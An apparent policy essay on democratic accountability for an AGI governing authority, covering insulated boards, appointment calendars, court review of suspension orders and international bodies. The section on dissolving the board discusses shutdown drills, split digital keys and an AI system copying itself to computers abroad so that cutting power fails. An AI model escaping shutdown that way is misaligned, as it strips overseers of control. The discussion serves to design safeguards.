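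Some militaries have kept formal powers over elected governments, a position similar to that of an insulated board with decisive AI capability. When Augusto Pinochet gave up Chile's presidency in 1990, he stayed on as army commander for eight years under a constitution that stopped presidents from dismissing commanders at will. A separate law gave the armed forces a tenth of the state copper company's export revenue, so the government couldn't cut off their funding. In 1993, after a newspaper reported that the courts were reopening a case involving Pinochet's son, soldiers in combat gear gathered across from the presidential palace. Presidents did not regain the power to dismiss commanders until 2005.

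Myanmar's 2008 constitution gave the army a quarter of the seats in parliament and required more than three quarters of the votes for any amendment. The army could therefore block any change to its own position. These generous guarantees did not keep elected government safe from the army, which seized full power in 2021 after its party badly lost an election.

Chile and Myanmar are imperfect comparisons, since both armies had already governed by force and wrote the rules to protect themselves, whereas an elected Congress would write an AGI board's charter. The cases become similar later, when the government wants to change the rules and the army or the board controls the means of coercion.

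### Seven years to change a majority

Long terms slow any correction by voters. Federal Reserve governors serve 14 years, and one of the seven terms ends on 31 January of each even-numbered year, an arrangement meant to insulate the board from day-to-day political pressure. If an AGI board copied this arrangement and nobody left early, a new president would have to fill four seats for a majority. That would take six years if the first seat opened as soon as the president took office, and eight if the president had just missed a vacancy.

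If the board followed the Fed's appointment calendar, a president who took office in January 2029 could fill seats in 2030, 2032, 2034 and 2036. A one-term president would appoint only two of the seven members. A two-term president would need seven years to appoint a majority and would leave office about a year later.

Real boards change faster. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve Board*, governors since 1936 have served 6.8 years on average. At that rate, about one seat a year would open on a board of seven, and a president could appoint a majority in roughly four years. But early departures are voluntary, so members who opposed a new president could stay. Fed governors may also remain after their terms end until a successor takes office, so a Senate that refused to confirm anyone could extend the old majority.

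METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, defined in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by how long a task takes a human expert. A model with a two-hour horizon would succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in the original data the horizon doubled every four months.

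| Time since the president took office | Seats filled, on the Fed's calendar | Growth in time horizon, doubling every four months | Growth, doubling once a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 8 times | 2 times |
| 3 years | 2 | 512 times | 8 times |
| 5 years | 3 | About 33,000 times | 32 times |
| 7 years | 4 | About 2 million times | 128 times |

The larger numbers aren't forecasts, since two million times a one-hour task is about a thousand years of full-time work, and it's hard to say what success on such a task would mean. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also find, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The tasks are mostly technical, and models remain weaker on work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Yet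 even if the horizon doubled only once a year, the board's systems could handle tasks 128 times as long by the time voters who elected a president to change AI policy got a majority on the board.

Shorter terms would help, but no schedule of appointments can both insulate a board from elections and keep pace with technology moving this fast. To guarantee a new president a majority within two years, a seven-member board would need terms of three and a half years, with one ending every six months. The horizon could still double six times in those two years, and the members would have much less protection from the president.

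### The danger of a single chain of command

Defenders of a board can answer that giving the same systems to a president would be worse. A president already commands the armed forces and can pardon subordinates who break federal law. A president has a personal stake in the next election and could use decisive AI capability to sway voters or to stay in office after losing, and voters could then no longer remove the people in the chain of command.

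The South Korean crisis of 2024 supports this reply, because it began when an elected president declared martial law. Legislators voted within hours to lift it, and some commanders held back. The legislators would have had less time if AI systems had faithfully obeyed the president. The problem was the order, so training those systems to follow their principal more reliably would have made the crisis worse.

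From this angle, a board's slow turnover looks like protection. A newly elected president with authoritarian ambitions would fill two of the seven seats in a first term. Misusing the systems would take four votes, and any of the other three members could warn Congress.

The reply is convincing against giving one person unchecked command of decisive AI, but it does less to justify the board. Seven people who share an outlook can convince themselves that the public is too ill-informed to be allowed to interfere, and no election forces them to stop. A bad president usually leaves after four or eight years, while a board that replaces itself gradually may never face a moment when the public expects it to go. An American president could probably also fire the members, so the board might lose its independence just when it was supposed to restrain an autocrat. Who sits on the board matters less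 than whether anyone can use the systems without the consent of people they don't control.

### Safeguards and their costs

Engineers can build such consent into the systems by splitting a digital key among several holders, so that the systems accept a sensitive order only if enough holders approve it. Suppose each holder independently has a 10 percent chance of approving an abusive order and a 10 percent chance of refusing a proper one.

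| Who must approve | Chance that an abusive order goes through | Chance that a proper order fails |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 10% | 10% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 27.1% |

Requiring approval from two of three keyholders reduces both kinds of error, while requiring all three nearly eliminates abuse but blocks more than a quarter of proper orders. The benefit disappears if the same president or party chooses all the holders, because they would then tend to approve the same abuses. Congress would want someone outside the executive branch to hold one key, and courts might object to that if the order concerned war. An AGI project could also have many keys and still leave the decision to one person. In the American nuclear force, two officers must act together to launch a missile, but they do so on the president's order.

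Expiry dates address a different danger, that a temporary arrangement becomes permanent through inertia. Forethought suggests governing an AGI project under an explicitly interim agreement that its members must renegotiate after a set number of years. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) compares periodic reauthorization to emergency powers that lapse unless someone renews them. But renewal can become routine, as it has for the national emergency over Iran, which American presidents have renewed every year since 1979. Renewal should therefore require a vote of Congress, despite the risk of deadlock. The expiry should also be a calendar date, because a body that controls the event meant to end it can keep postponing that event, as Robert Moses did.

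Legislative override is the weakest safeguard against a board that the president supports, because the president can veto the law. In 2019 both houses voted to end American military involvement in Yemen's war, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the Senate fell short of the two thirds needed to override him. An expiry date on the board's powers avoids this problem because they lapse unless a new law renews them.

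Each of these safeguards depends on outsiders knowing what the systems do. Forethought recommends comprehensive logs of the government's use of AI, mandatory outside audits and a right for national security whistleblowers to speak to Congress. These measures could expose a plan while others still had time to stop it, but they would also give more people access to secrets that a rival country would like to steal. Forethought also favors training government AI to follow the law and not just instructions, which could restore some of the refusals that human staff used to provide. But someone must decide which laws the AI applies and how sure it must be before it refuses, and if the board decides, it could train the AI not to refuse.

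A second project with comparable systems could prevent any board from having a monopoly. *Should there be just one western AGI project* lists greater concentration of power among the effects of centralizing development, but leaves open how much power would concentrate even without centralization, and how well a single project could use checks and balances. Two projects might watch each other, but they might also race and cut corners on safety to stay ahead.

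### Who could dissolve the board

Suppose Congress has repealed the board's charter, the president has dismissed its members and a court has ordered them out, but they refuse to go. Those acts provide the authority to stop the board's AI system, but someone still has to cut the electricity, revoke the digital keys or walk into the data center. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish the authority to stop a system from the technical ability to do so, and argue that one without the other gives little protection.

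The technical ability to shut down the board's AI has to belong to people who don't work for the board and don't rely on its systems. If the army's communications run on the board's AI, an order to surround the data center might arrive late or not at all. If the AI has copied itself to computers abroad, cutting the data center's power won't stop it. Congress could put the power supply and one set of keys under separate officials, keep a means of communication that doesn't use the board's systems, and forbid the board from running any service that the country couldn't replace within, say, a month. That last rule would require paying for backups and giving up some of what the AI could do.

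Those officials would also have to practice shutting the systems down. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that a stop authority nobody has used or tested "is a claim, not a fact". An annual drill, in which outsiders shut the systems down without the board's help, would show whether the power supply and the keys still gave them control. The drill would disrupt the systems' work, and each year the board could offer better reasons to postpone it. If the drill becomes too dangerous to hold, Congress should treat that as evidence that the board is already beyond its control.

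If the drill failed, there might be no lawful way to dissolve the board. The public would have to hope that the board's staff walked out, or that its members disagreed or chose to obey. Chile's generals gave up their powers gradually, through negotiation, but Myanmar's kept theirs. Congress therefore has to secure a way to dissolve an AGI board before it lets the board operate decisive systems.

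## Courts as a check on an insulated authority

A licensing board needs courts to enforce its orders, which gives judges power over it. Defenders of independent agencies often point to that power when critics complain that nobody controls the agencies. Judges can make a board explain its decisions and obey its statute, but they can't decide how much risk the country should accept, and voters can't instruct or replace federal judges.

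### Law, facts and predictions

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs most lawsuits against federal agencies, separates questions of law from questions of fact and policy. For forty years, the Chevron doctrine required judges to accept an agency's permissible reading of an unclear statute, even if they would have read it differently. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six justices, held that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. They can still learn from the agency's view, especially if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time.

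Sometimes, however, the best reading of a statute is that Congress gave the agency a choice. Roberts's examples include laws with flexible words such as "reasonable". He also cites a law requiring reports of nuclear defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard", a term Congress told the NRC to define. The judge then sets the limits of the agency's discretion and checks its reasoning within them. Congress could give an AGI authority the same freedom by telling it to define a key term. At oral argument, Justice Kagan cited AI as an example of a subject on which Congress knows it will leave gaps. After Loper Bright, Congress has to show that it meant the agency to fill those gaps.

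The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* predicts that the ruling will matter most in the lower courts. The Supreme Court had not deferred to an agency under Chevron since 2016, but lower courts had continued to do so. Those courts would hear nearly all cases involving an AGI authority.

Judges review facts and policy more leniently, and overturn a decision only if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The leading example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co.* (1983). In 1981 the federal auto safety agency repealed a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts, although a year earlier it had estimated that such devices would save 9,000 lives annually. It explained that carmakers planned to install belts that people could easily detach. The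 Court found this explanation inadequate, partly because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone.

Under State Farm, an agency usually loses if it relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem, contradicts its own evidence, or reaches a wholly implausible conclusion. The court may not uphold the decision by supplying a better reason that the agency did not give.

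Eighteen days earlier, the U.S. Supreme Court had applied the same test leniently in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The NRC had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently buried nuclear waste would not leak, and Justice Sandra Day O'Connor upheld that assumption for a unanimous Court. She wrote that judges must generally be most deferential when an agency makes predictions in its own field "at the frontiers of science". It helped that the NRC had disclosed the uncertainties and deliberately overestimated other releases of radiation. O'Connor left the question of whether to rely on nuclear power to legislatures, agencies and ultimately "the populace as a whole".

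An AGI authority would make predictions like this constantly. If it published its doubts along with its predictions, a company would have more success attacking gaps in the authority's reasoning than attacking the predictions themselves.

In 2025 the Court called for even more deference in Seven County, a case about an 88-mile crude-oil railway in Utah. Opponents objected that a 3,600-page environmental study had not examined the extra drilling and refining in enough detail. All eight participating justices ruled for the railway, and five told judges to give agencies "substantial deference" on the scope and detail of such studies. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) interprets this narrowly, because the environmental statute requires only a report. A law telling an AGI authority to stop dangerous models would require more than a report, so the ordinary test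 would presumably apply.

### Powers that Congress must grant clearly

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) have "no doubt" that judges would apply the doctrine to AI licensing and conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law. A statute that expressly let the authority suspend a dangerous model would probably satisfy the doctrine. The authority would have a much weaker case if it used the same provision to halt all AI training in the country.

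The U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) left the future of the major questions doctrine less certain. Six justices held that a 1977 emergency law, which lets the president "regulate" imports, does not authorize tariffs, but only Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the doctrine. The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) describes it as more tenuous now. An AGI authority shouldn't count on the doctrine being weaker, because the three dissenters had all joined the 2022 decision that used it to strike down a climate rule, and they might well apply it to a domestic AI regulator.

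Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett also refused to make an exception to the doctrine for emergency statutes. This supports Sunstein's suggestion that Congress explicitly authorize emergency orders against catastrophic threats. The drawback of the doctrine, as *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* points out, is that Congress must speak clearly on the same technical questions it delegated because it struggles with them.

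Congress can also be too vague. Under the nondelegation doctrine, it cannot give away its power to legislate, so it must supply an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court kept this lenient test and upheld a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service. The statute told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect "sufficient" money, and the Court read that word as setting both a minimum and a maximum. A Harvard Law Review comment, also titled *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), notes that the Court has struck down statutes on nondelegation grounds only twice, both times in 1935. A power to suspend models that pose an "unreasonable catastrophic risk" would probably survive a nondelegation challenge, especially if Congress listed the harms it meant.

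The FCC ruling is also relevant to proposals for private AI testers. The Court allowed a private company to estimate the subsidy fund's costs and revenues because the FCC can revise the figures and has the final say. The Court contrasted this with a 1936 case in which Congress had unlawfully let some coal producers make rules for the rest. An AGI authority could probably use private test results too, provided it could reject them.

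An AGI authority might not be able to impose fines through its own hearings. In SEC v. Jarkesy (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not fine people for fraud this way, because the Seventh Amendment gave the accused a right to a jury, and a later appeal to a court was not enough. Breaking an AI safety rule is less like the cases that juries traditionally decided than fraud is, so the ruling may not extend to it. But it would be legally safer for an AGI authority to sue for fines in federal court, and Sunstein's commission might have to do the same. A jury of ordinary citizens would then decide whether a company had broken the rules, a form of public participation that most plans for an expert board lack.

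### A suspended model

Suppose the authority can suspend any model that poses an "unreasonable catastrophic risk". Its testers conclude, partly from classified intelligence, that a model already on sale can help amateurs make a dangerous virus, so the authority suspends it. The company can sue because it is losing revenue, and a hospital that relied on the model might be able to sue too. The table shows how a judge would probably treat the company's main arguments.

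| The company's argument | The judge's approach |
|---|---|
| This harm isn't "catastrophic" | Decides the meaning independently. An epidemic would qualify, but job losses might not. |
| The risk isn't "unreasonable" | Gives the authority some freedom, because Congress chose a flexible word. |
| The tests were wrong | Asks whether the evidence reasonably supports the finding. |
| The forecast is speculative | Defers most, especially if the authority disclosed its uncertainty. |
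| A filter would have been enough | Probably rules for the company if the authority ignored this obvious alternative. |
| The order violates free speech | Decides the constitutional question independently. |

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect a model's weights but may protect some of what people write with the model. They still expect courts to uphold licensing, but warn that some judges may find the danger of losing control of AI too abstract. They think a biological weapon would be a more persuasive example.

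Judges normally decide from the documents the authority had when it acted, including classified ones that the company may never see. In Ralls v. CFIUS (2014), a Chinese-owned company challenged a presidential order to sell its American wind farms. The appeals court held that the company had a right to see and answer the unclassified evidence, but not the classified evidence. In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld the law requiring TikTok's sale or ban without relying on the secret evidence that the government had filed. A judge couldn't do the same if the only strong evidence against a model were secret.

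Judges have traditionally presumed that officials act properly, which makes them more willing to accept secret evidence. Goodman, Watt and colleagues (2026), in *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (4th edition)*, document conduct that has led courts to stop presuming this of the administration. An AGI authority with a reputation for candor might keep judges' trust when the rest of the government had lost it. That would be a practical advantage of independence, though a president who could fire its members could quickly destroy it.

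The company's next problem is how long a case can take. Anthropic won a preliminary injunction against the Pentagon within about a month and a final judgment in August, according to Techdirt's *administrative procedure act* archive. Two small businesses that challenged the tariffs also won an early injunction, in May 2025, but it was put on hold within days, according to Harvard Undergraduate Law Review's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. The Supreme Court ruled nine months later, after the government had collected more than $200 billion. The government can refund a tariff, but if a company has to wait a year to sell its model, the model may be obsolete by the time the company wins.

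The request for a preliminary injunction is the decisive stage when a company challenges a suspension order from the authority. The company must show that it will probably win and that waiting would cause it irreparable harm. The judge also weighs the harm to each side and the public interest, and a claim of catastrophe can outweigh almost anything else. Suppose the authority estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths. The expected loss is 1,000 lives, or $10 billion at $10 million per life. A judge who gave that estimate only a 10 percent chance of being right, and otherwise saw no danger, would still count an expected loss of $1 billion. If the company stood to lose $500 million, the judge might leave the suspension in force even while expecting the company to win. This protects the public if the danger is real, but it also gives the authority a reason to include an alarming risk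 estimate in every order.

### A dangerous model that the authority allows

If the authority saw the same test results and did nothing, the people at risk would have much more trouble getting a court to hear their case. In Heckler v. Chaney (1985), death row prisoners had asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to stop states from executing people with drugs it had not approved for that use. The FDA refused, and the Supreme Court held that judges generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. The Court reasoned that agencies have to set priorities and that inaction usually coerces nobody. Congress can make such decisions reviewable by setting guidelines for enforcement, but a statute under which the authority "may" suspend a model contains none.

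Under a licensing system, judges could review the authority's decision to grant a license, because granting one is an agency action. Repealing a safety rule is also an action, and the Supreme Court held in State Farm that an agency must justify a repeal more fully than a failure to adopt a rule. If Congress gives the authority only a power to suspend models, courts may be unable to review its failure to use that power.

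Even when an approval is reviewable, a challenger needs standing, which means a concrete injury, actual or imminent, that the approval caused and a court can remedy. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously dismissed a lawsuit by doctors who thought the FDA had made an abortion pill too easy to obtain, because the doctors neither prescribed nor used it. A year later, in NRC v. Texas, the Court rejected Texas's challenge to a license for storing nuclear waste in the state, because Texas had commented on the application but had never become a party to the proceeding, as a license applicant automatically does.

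The rules on standing are especially ill-suited to catastrophic risks. In 2006 a federal appeals court let an environmental group with nearly 500,000 members challenge a rule on a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. By one estimate, the rule gave each member a 1 in 200,000 lifetime risk of skin cancer, so two or three members could be expected to develop it. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one case was about 92 percent.

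If an AI model posed the same risk to each member through a single disaster that would kill them all, there would be a 99.9995 percent chance that nobody in the group was harmed. A judge could easily call that injury speculative, even though the possible harm is far worse.

*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) describes earlier attempts to bring such risks to court. One lawsuit concerned Cassini, a NASA spacecraft that carried plutonium, and another concerned a particle collider that some people feared might create matter that could destroy the Earth. Neither lawsuit led to meaningful review of whether the risk was acceptable.

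The easiest plaintiff to find might be a rival company losing sales to the approved model. In 2025 the Supreme Court let fuel producers challenge the federal approval of California's vehicle-emission rules because those rules reduced demand for their fuel. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that the decision would reinforce the impression that moneyed interests get into court more easily than ordinary citizens. A rival AI company might have strong evidence of danger, but it could also drop the case in return for a business deal.

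Human rights law may offer another route outside the United States. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that concerned people could use it to test how far states must act against existential risks from AI. Climate law provides a partial precedent. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an association of older Swiss women who argued that their government had done too little about climate change, though it rejected the individual women's claims.

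### How much the imbalance favors developers

Developers can challenge a halt much more easily than outsiders can challenge an approval, and this could influence decisions that never reach a court. Suppose companies challenge 80 percent of halts and win 30 percent of those cases, while outsiders challenge 5 percent of approvals and win 10 percent. The authority would then lose court cases on 24 percent of its halts but only 0.5 percent of its approvals. Officials who disliked losing would favor approval, even if no company had captured them.

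The Utah railway shows that outsiders can sometimes stop a project. The federal transportation board approved the line in December 2021, but a county and several environmental groups won in the appeals court. Construction still had not begun in May 2025, according to Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration*. People worried about an AI model might lack both advantages that the railway's opponents had, a law requiring an environmental study and a project in a known place.

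The Supreme Court's ruling in that case also made such victories less useful. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* notes that a judge need not always cancel an approval while the agency corrects its environmental study. Marotta, in *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County*, expects more projects to go ahead even when a court finds an error. If judges treated AI approvals the same way, a company could publish a model's weights while the authority was still rewriting its explanation, and the correction would come too late to prevent the release.

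One reason to treat halts and approvals differently is that a halt uses the state's power against a particular company, which deserves a chance to defend itself. Another is that officials may be too cautious without pressure from the courts, because the public can see the victims of a bad approval but rarely learns who would have benefited from a blocked model. In ordinary cases, the threat of a developer's lawsuit may usefully offset that caution. That threat is more dangerous when the harm is rare and irreversible, since officials could approve risky models for years before a disaster led anyone to blame them.

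Congress could reduce the imbalance by requiring the authority to give written reasons for approving any release, and by delaying the release briefly so that people could sue first. It could also write that the authority "shall" suspend any model that fails a specified test, because judges can order an agency to take a specific step required by law. Letting states and civic groups join licensing proceedings as parties would solve the problem Texas faced, though they would still need a concrete injury to sue. But determined opponents could then delay every model, including useful ones, so Congress would also have to set strict deadlines for the courts.

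### Judges whom nobody elected

Federal judges serve for life and no president can fire them, so they are even more insulated than an AGI board would be. That makes court review a strange remedy for the democratic complaint that unelected people make the decisions. Kagan made a related point in her Loper Bright dissent, accusing the majority of turning itself into the country's "administrative czar". Roberts answered that interpreting a statute is legal work, not policymaking, and that judges must respect any discretion Congress has given the agency.

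Roberts's answer works best for clear limits. If the authority suspended a model because it might eliminate jobs, and a judge ruled that job losses aren't a "catastrophic risk", the judge would return the question to elected politicians, who could amend the statute if they disagreed. The answer is weaker for a word like "unreasonable", because deciding what it covers involves judging how much danger is tolerable. A deadlocked Congress might leave the judge's view in place for years. Congress could avoid much of this problem by setting the risk limit itself.

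Judicial review can support democracy even though judges aren't elected. It forces officials to give public reasons that voters and legislators can use, and it stops officials from quietly replacing the goals that Congress chose. But a judge can uphold a decision that most voters oppose, because the judge decides only whether it was lawful and adequately explained.

Since *Slaughter*, the courts' most valuable role may be to check a president's influence over the authority. The president can fire members who refuse to punish a company, but their replacements still have to give reasons that fit the evidence. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked the Commerce Department from adding a citizenship question to the census because its stated reason appeared contrived. A judge could likewise reject a safety order that was really political retaliation. Judicial review protects a company the president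 wants to punish, but it does much less when the president wants to favor one, because people harmed by a corrupt approval may not have standing to sue.

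## An international AGI authority and the democratic deficit

An international AGI authority could govern a risk that crosses borders, but it would be further from voters than any national board. That distance would add to its democratic deficit, the gap between a body's power and the influence that the people it governs have over it. American courts can overturn an American agency's orders, but most international organizations answer to no court with comparable power.

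### Proposals since 2023

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that superintelligence would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). By July UN Secretary-General António Guterres was backing calls for a new UN body on AI. The Express Tribune's *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* reports that he named the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as models. These bodies do very different work, since the IAEA inspects nuclear facilities, the aviation body writes standards that states enforce, and the climate panel only reviews research.

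Later proposals were more specific. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties to draft a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024) proposed a UN body to regulate AGI. Under a 2025 plan described in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the United States and China would negotiate an initial agency by 2028. Many of these plans assume that inspectors can tell what a chip is computing, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the tools for this aren't yet good enough.

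In May 2026 OpenAI supported a global AI body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) want an international agency because they think neither a handful of companies nor a few powerful states should decide AI's future. In September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the UN Security Council for safeguards. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the same meeting that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure", as ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports.

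On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres called on states to begin discussing a global framework for managing AI risks. The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, and independent oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged states to finish it within a year. The next day he repeated the call at the Security Council and added that AI companies must be accountable too, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

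So far this is only a request. A secretary-general can't make states negotiate, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor would have to press for the deadline against American opposition. The two leading AI powers have been willing to make a smaller deal on AI incidents, which the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes as "narrow".

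### Who would have a vote

Every member of the IAEA has one vote in its General Conference, but a 35-member Board of Governors makes most of the important decisions. The outgoing board designates 13 of the next board's members, mainly countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the conference elects the other 22. No country has a veto in either body. The board appoints the director general for four years, with the conference's approval.

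The International Atomic Energy Agency can't close a reactor. If a country breaks its inspection agreement, the agency's board can report it to the Security Council, where five countries have vetoes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes the same five as nuclear powers and doesn't require them to accept full inspections. If an AGI authority copied that exemption, the United States and China, where the leading laboratories are, wouldn't have to accept full inspections either.

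Three detailed proposals for AI distribute votes very differently. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban large training runs under a council that initially consists of the United States and China. *Article III*, part of a rival draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would create an agency with a conference of all members and a smaller council. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) would have nine founding countries build AGI together, on the model of Intelsat, the satellite organization. The last column of the table uses current population estimates.

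| Proposal | Who votes | What a decision needs | Share of the world's people whose countries are sure of a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China council | The two countries, though others may join | Both must agree | About 21% |
| *Article III* | Every member in the conference; 15 countries on the council, including the Security Council's five permanent members | A majority of the council for most decisions; two thirds to appoint or recall the director-general | Everyone, if every country joins |
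| Forethought's AGI project | Countries, in proportion to their investment; the US has 52% | A majority; for major decisions, two thirds of votes and two thirds of the founders | About 9% |

*Article III* looks the fairest of these, but the US government would probably find it the hardest to accept, because it would give the United States one council vote in fifteen and no veto. Giving countries equal votes also doesn't give their citizens an equal say. The 97 least populous UN members could form a majority in the conference, although they contain less than 5 percent of the world's people.

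Forethought gives the United States most of the votes because it doubts that the country would join otherwise, and admits that its founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". The United States could block any major decision but would need five other founders to make one. Companies may buy some of the 23 percent of shares on offer, but only countries may vote. If companies bought all 23 percent and the treaty ignored those shares when counting votes, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5 percent. It would then meet the two-thirds requirement alone, and only the need for the founders' separate consent would restrain it.

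Votes also matter less if one country has the computing hardware. Half of the project's data centers would be in the United States, so Forethought would give every founding government a kill switch and split the encrypted model weights among them. Six of the nine founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. These safeguards may protect Canada better than its share of the votes.

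### The argument over the European Union

Political scientists have argued about the same problems for decades in the European Union, which makes binding law for about 450 million people. Andreas Follesdal and Simon Hix (2006), in *Why There Is a Democratic Deficit in the EU*, set out five common charges:

- Power has moved from national parliaments to ministers and officials who meet in Brussels.
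- The European Parliament is too weak to make up for this.
- European elections are mostly fought over national issues, so voters can't use them to choose a European policy.
- The institutions are remote and hard to understand.
- As a result, policy drifts away from what most voters want.

An AGI authority would have no elected parliament, and the chain from voter to official would be long. An American who disliked a ruling under the US–China agreement would have to help elect a president who cared about it. The president would then instruct the American representative, who could veto a decision by the technical body that runs the agreement. Recalling the body's director-general or adopting a new policy would also require China's consent. A Chinese citizen couldn't take the first step, because China has no competitive national elections.

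Majone defends the EU as he defends independent agencies generally, arguing that unelected officials may pursue policies that leave almost everyone better off. Andrew Moravcsik (2002), in *In Defence of the "Democratic Deficit"*, argues that critics compare the EU with an ideal that no real government meets. The EU's budget is only about 1 percent of its members' economic output, it has no army, and it usually needs much more than a simple majority to act. Elected national governments control its main decisions, and it specializes in matters such as central banking that democracies often delegate at home.

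Moravcsik's defense depends on the EU being weak. It would cover a body that compared test results, but not one that ran the world's only AGI project and might be stronger than any of its members. ICT4Peace (2026) suggests a body closer to the kind he defends. States would keep their own AI rules and share standards only for the most dangerous systems, as they did after 2008 for banks whose failure could endanger the global financial system. Nabil's *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* proposes updating existing UN institutions instead of creating a new agency, because AI raises different problems in different fields.

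Follesdal and Hix reply to Majone that most policies have losers. They reply to Moravcsik that voters work out what they want by hearing rival leaders argue, so a system without that contest can't show that its policies are the ones voters would choose. This is a serious problem for an AGI authority, where nobody would have the job of arguing that the current limit on training was too strict or too loose. National parliaments could provide some of this debate. Denmark's parliament gives ministers a mandate before important votes in Brussels, and other legislatures could do the same before votes on AGI, though governments would then find it harder to compromise.

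Fritz Scharpf (1999), in *Governing in Europe*, distinguishes between legitimacy that comes from participation and legitimacy that comes from results. Participation confers legitimacy only if people share enough of a common identity to accept being outvoted. Scharpf doubted that Europeans did, and humanity as a whole surely shares less. An international AGI authority would therefore have to rely mostly on results, but the public would notice a catastrophe it had prevented, its best possible result, much less easily than medicines it had delayed.

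### The European Central Bank

The European Central Bank (ECB) depends more on results for its legitimacy than any other EU institution. The EU treaties forbid it to take instructions from any government and forbid governments to try to influence it. Its six executive board members each serve a single eight-year term. Only the EU's Court of Justice can remove one, and only if the bank's own leaders ask. The US Congress can change the Federal Reserve's statute by passing a law, but changing the ECB's independence would require all 27 EU governments to agree and every member state to ratify the change. The treaties require the bank to keep prices stable, and the bank itself defined this as 2 percent inflation.

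By that measure the bank did well in its first twenty years, with inflation averaging a little under 2 percent. But during the euro crisis it went far beyond setting interest rates. In November 2010 its president, Jean-Claude Trichet, warned Ireland's finance minister that further emergency lending to Irish banks depended on the government requesting an international rescue and committing to budget cuts. Irish voters voted the government out three months later, but its successor had to carry out most of the same program. In August 2011 the bank sent Italy a list of reforms, including changes to pensions and labor law, days before it began buying Italian government bonds.

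In 2012 Trichet's successor, Mario Draghi, promised to do "whatever it takes" to save the euro, and the panic eased. From 2015 the bank bought more than €2 trillion of public-sector bonds to raise inflation. Many economists think its actions saved the currency. Governments never amended the bank's treaty mandate to authorize these actions, though several were glad the bank had acted in their place.

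A group of Germans challenged the bond purchases. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the program in 2018, but in May 2020 the German Constitutional Court ruled by seven votes to one that the EU court's judgment was "simply not comprehensible" and didn't bind Germany. It held that the ECB had exceeded its powers by failing to show that it had weighed the program's side effects, for example on savers and house prices. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, would have to stop taking part unless the ECB supplied that reasoning within three months.

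In response to the ruling, the ECB let the German government and parliament see internal documents. Parliament declared itself satisfied, and the bank continued its purchases without changing its policy. The European Commission began legal action against Germany in 2021 because it feared that courts elsewhere would also start choosing which EU rulings to obey. It dropped the case after Germany promised to respect EU law.

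An AGI authority could expand in the same way. If it controlled access to computing power, governments in a crisis might ask it to do things its treaty never mentioned, and it could set conditions as the ECB did in Ireland. National courts would be a very uneven check. The German court had leverage because the Bundesbank made about a quarter of the purchases. An American court could similarly cripple an AGI authority by ordering officials to stop cooperating, since so many of the laboratories are American, but the same ruling from a Kenyan court would have almost no effect.

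### Standards short of democracy

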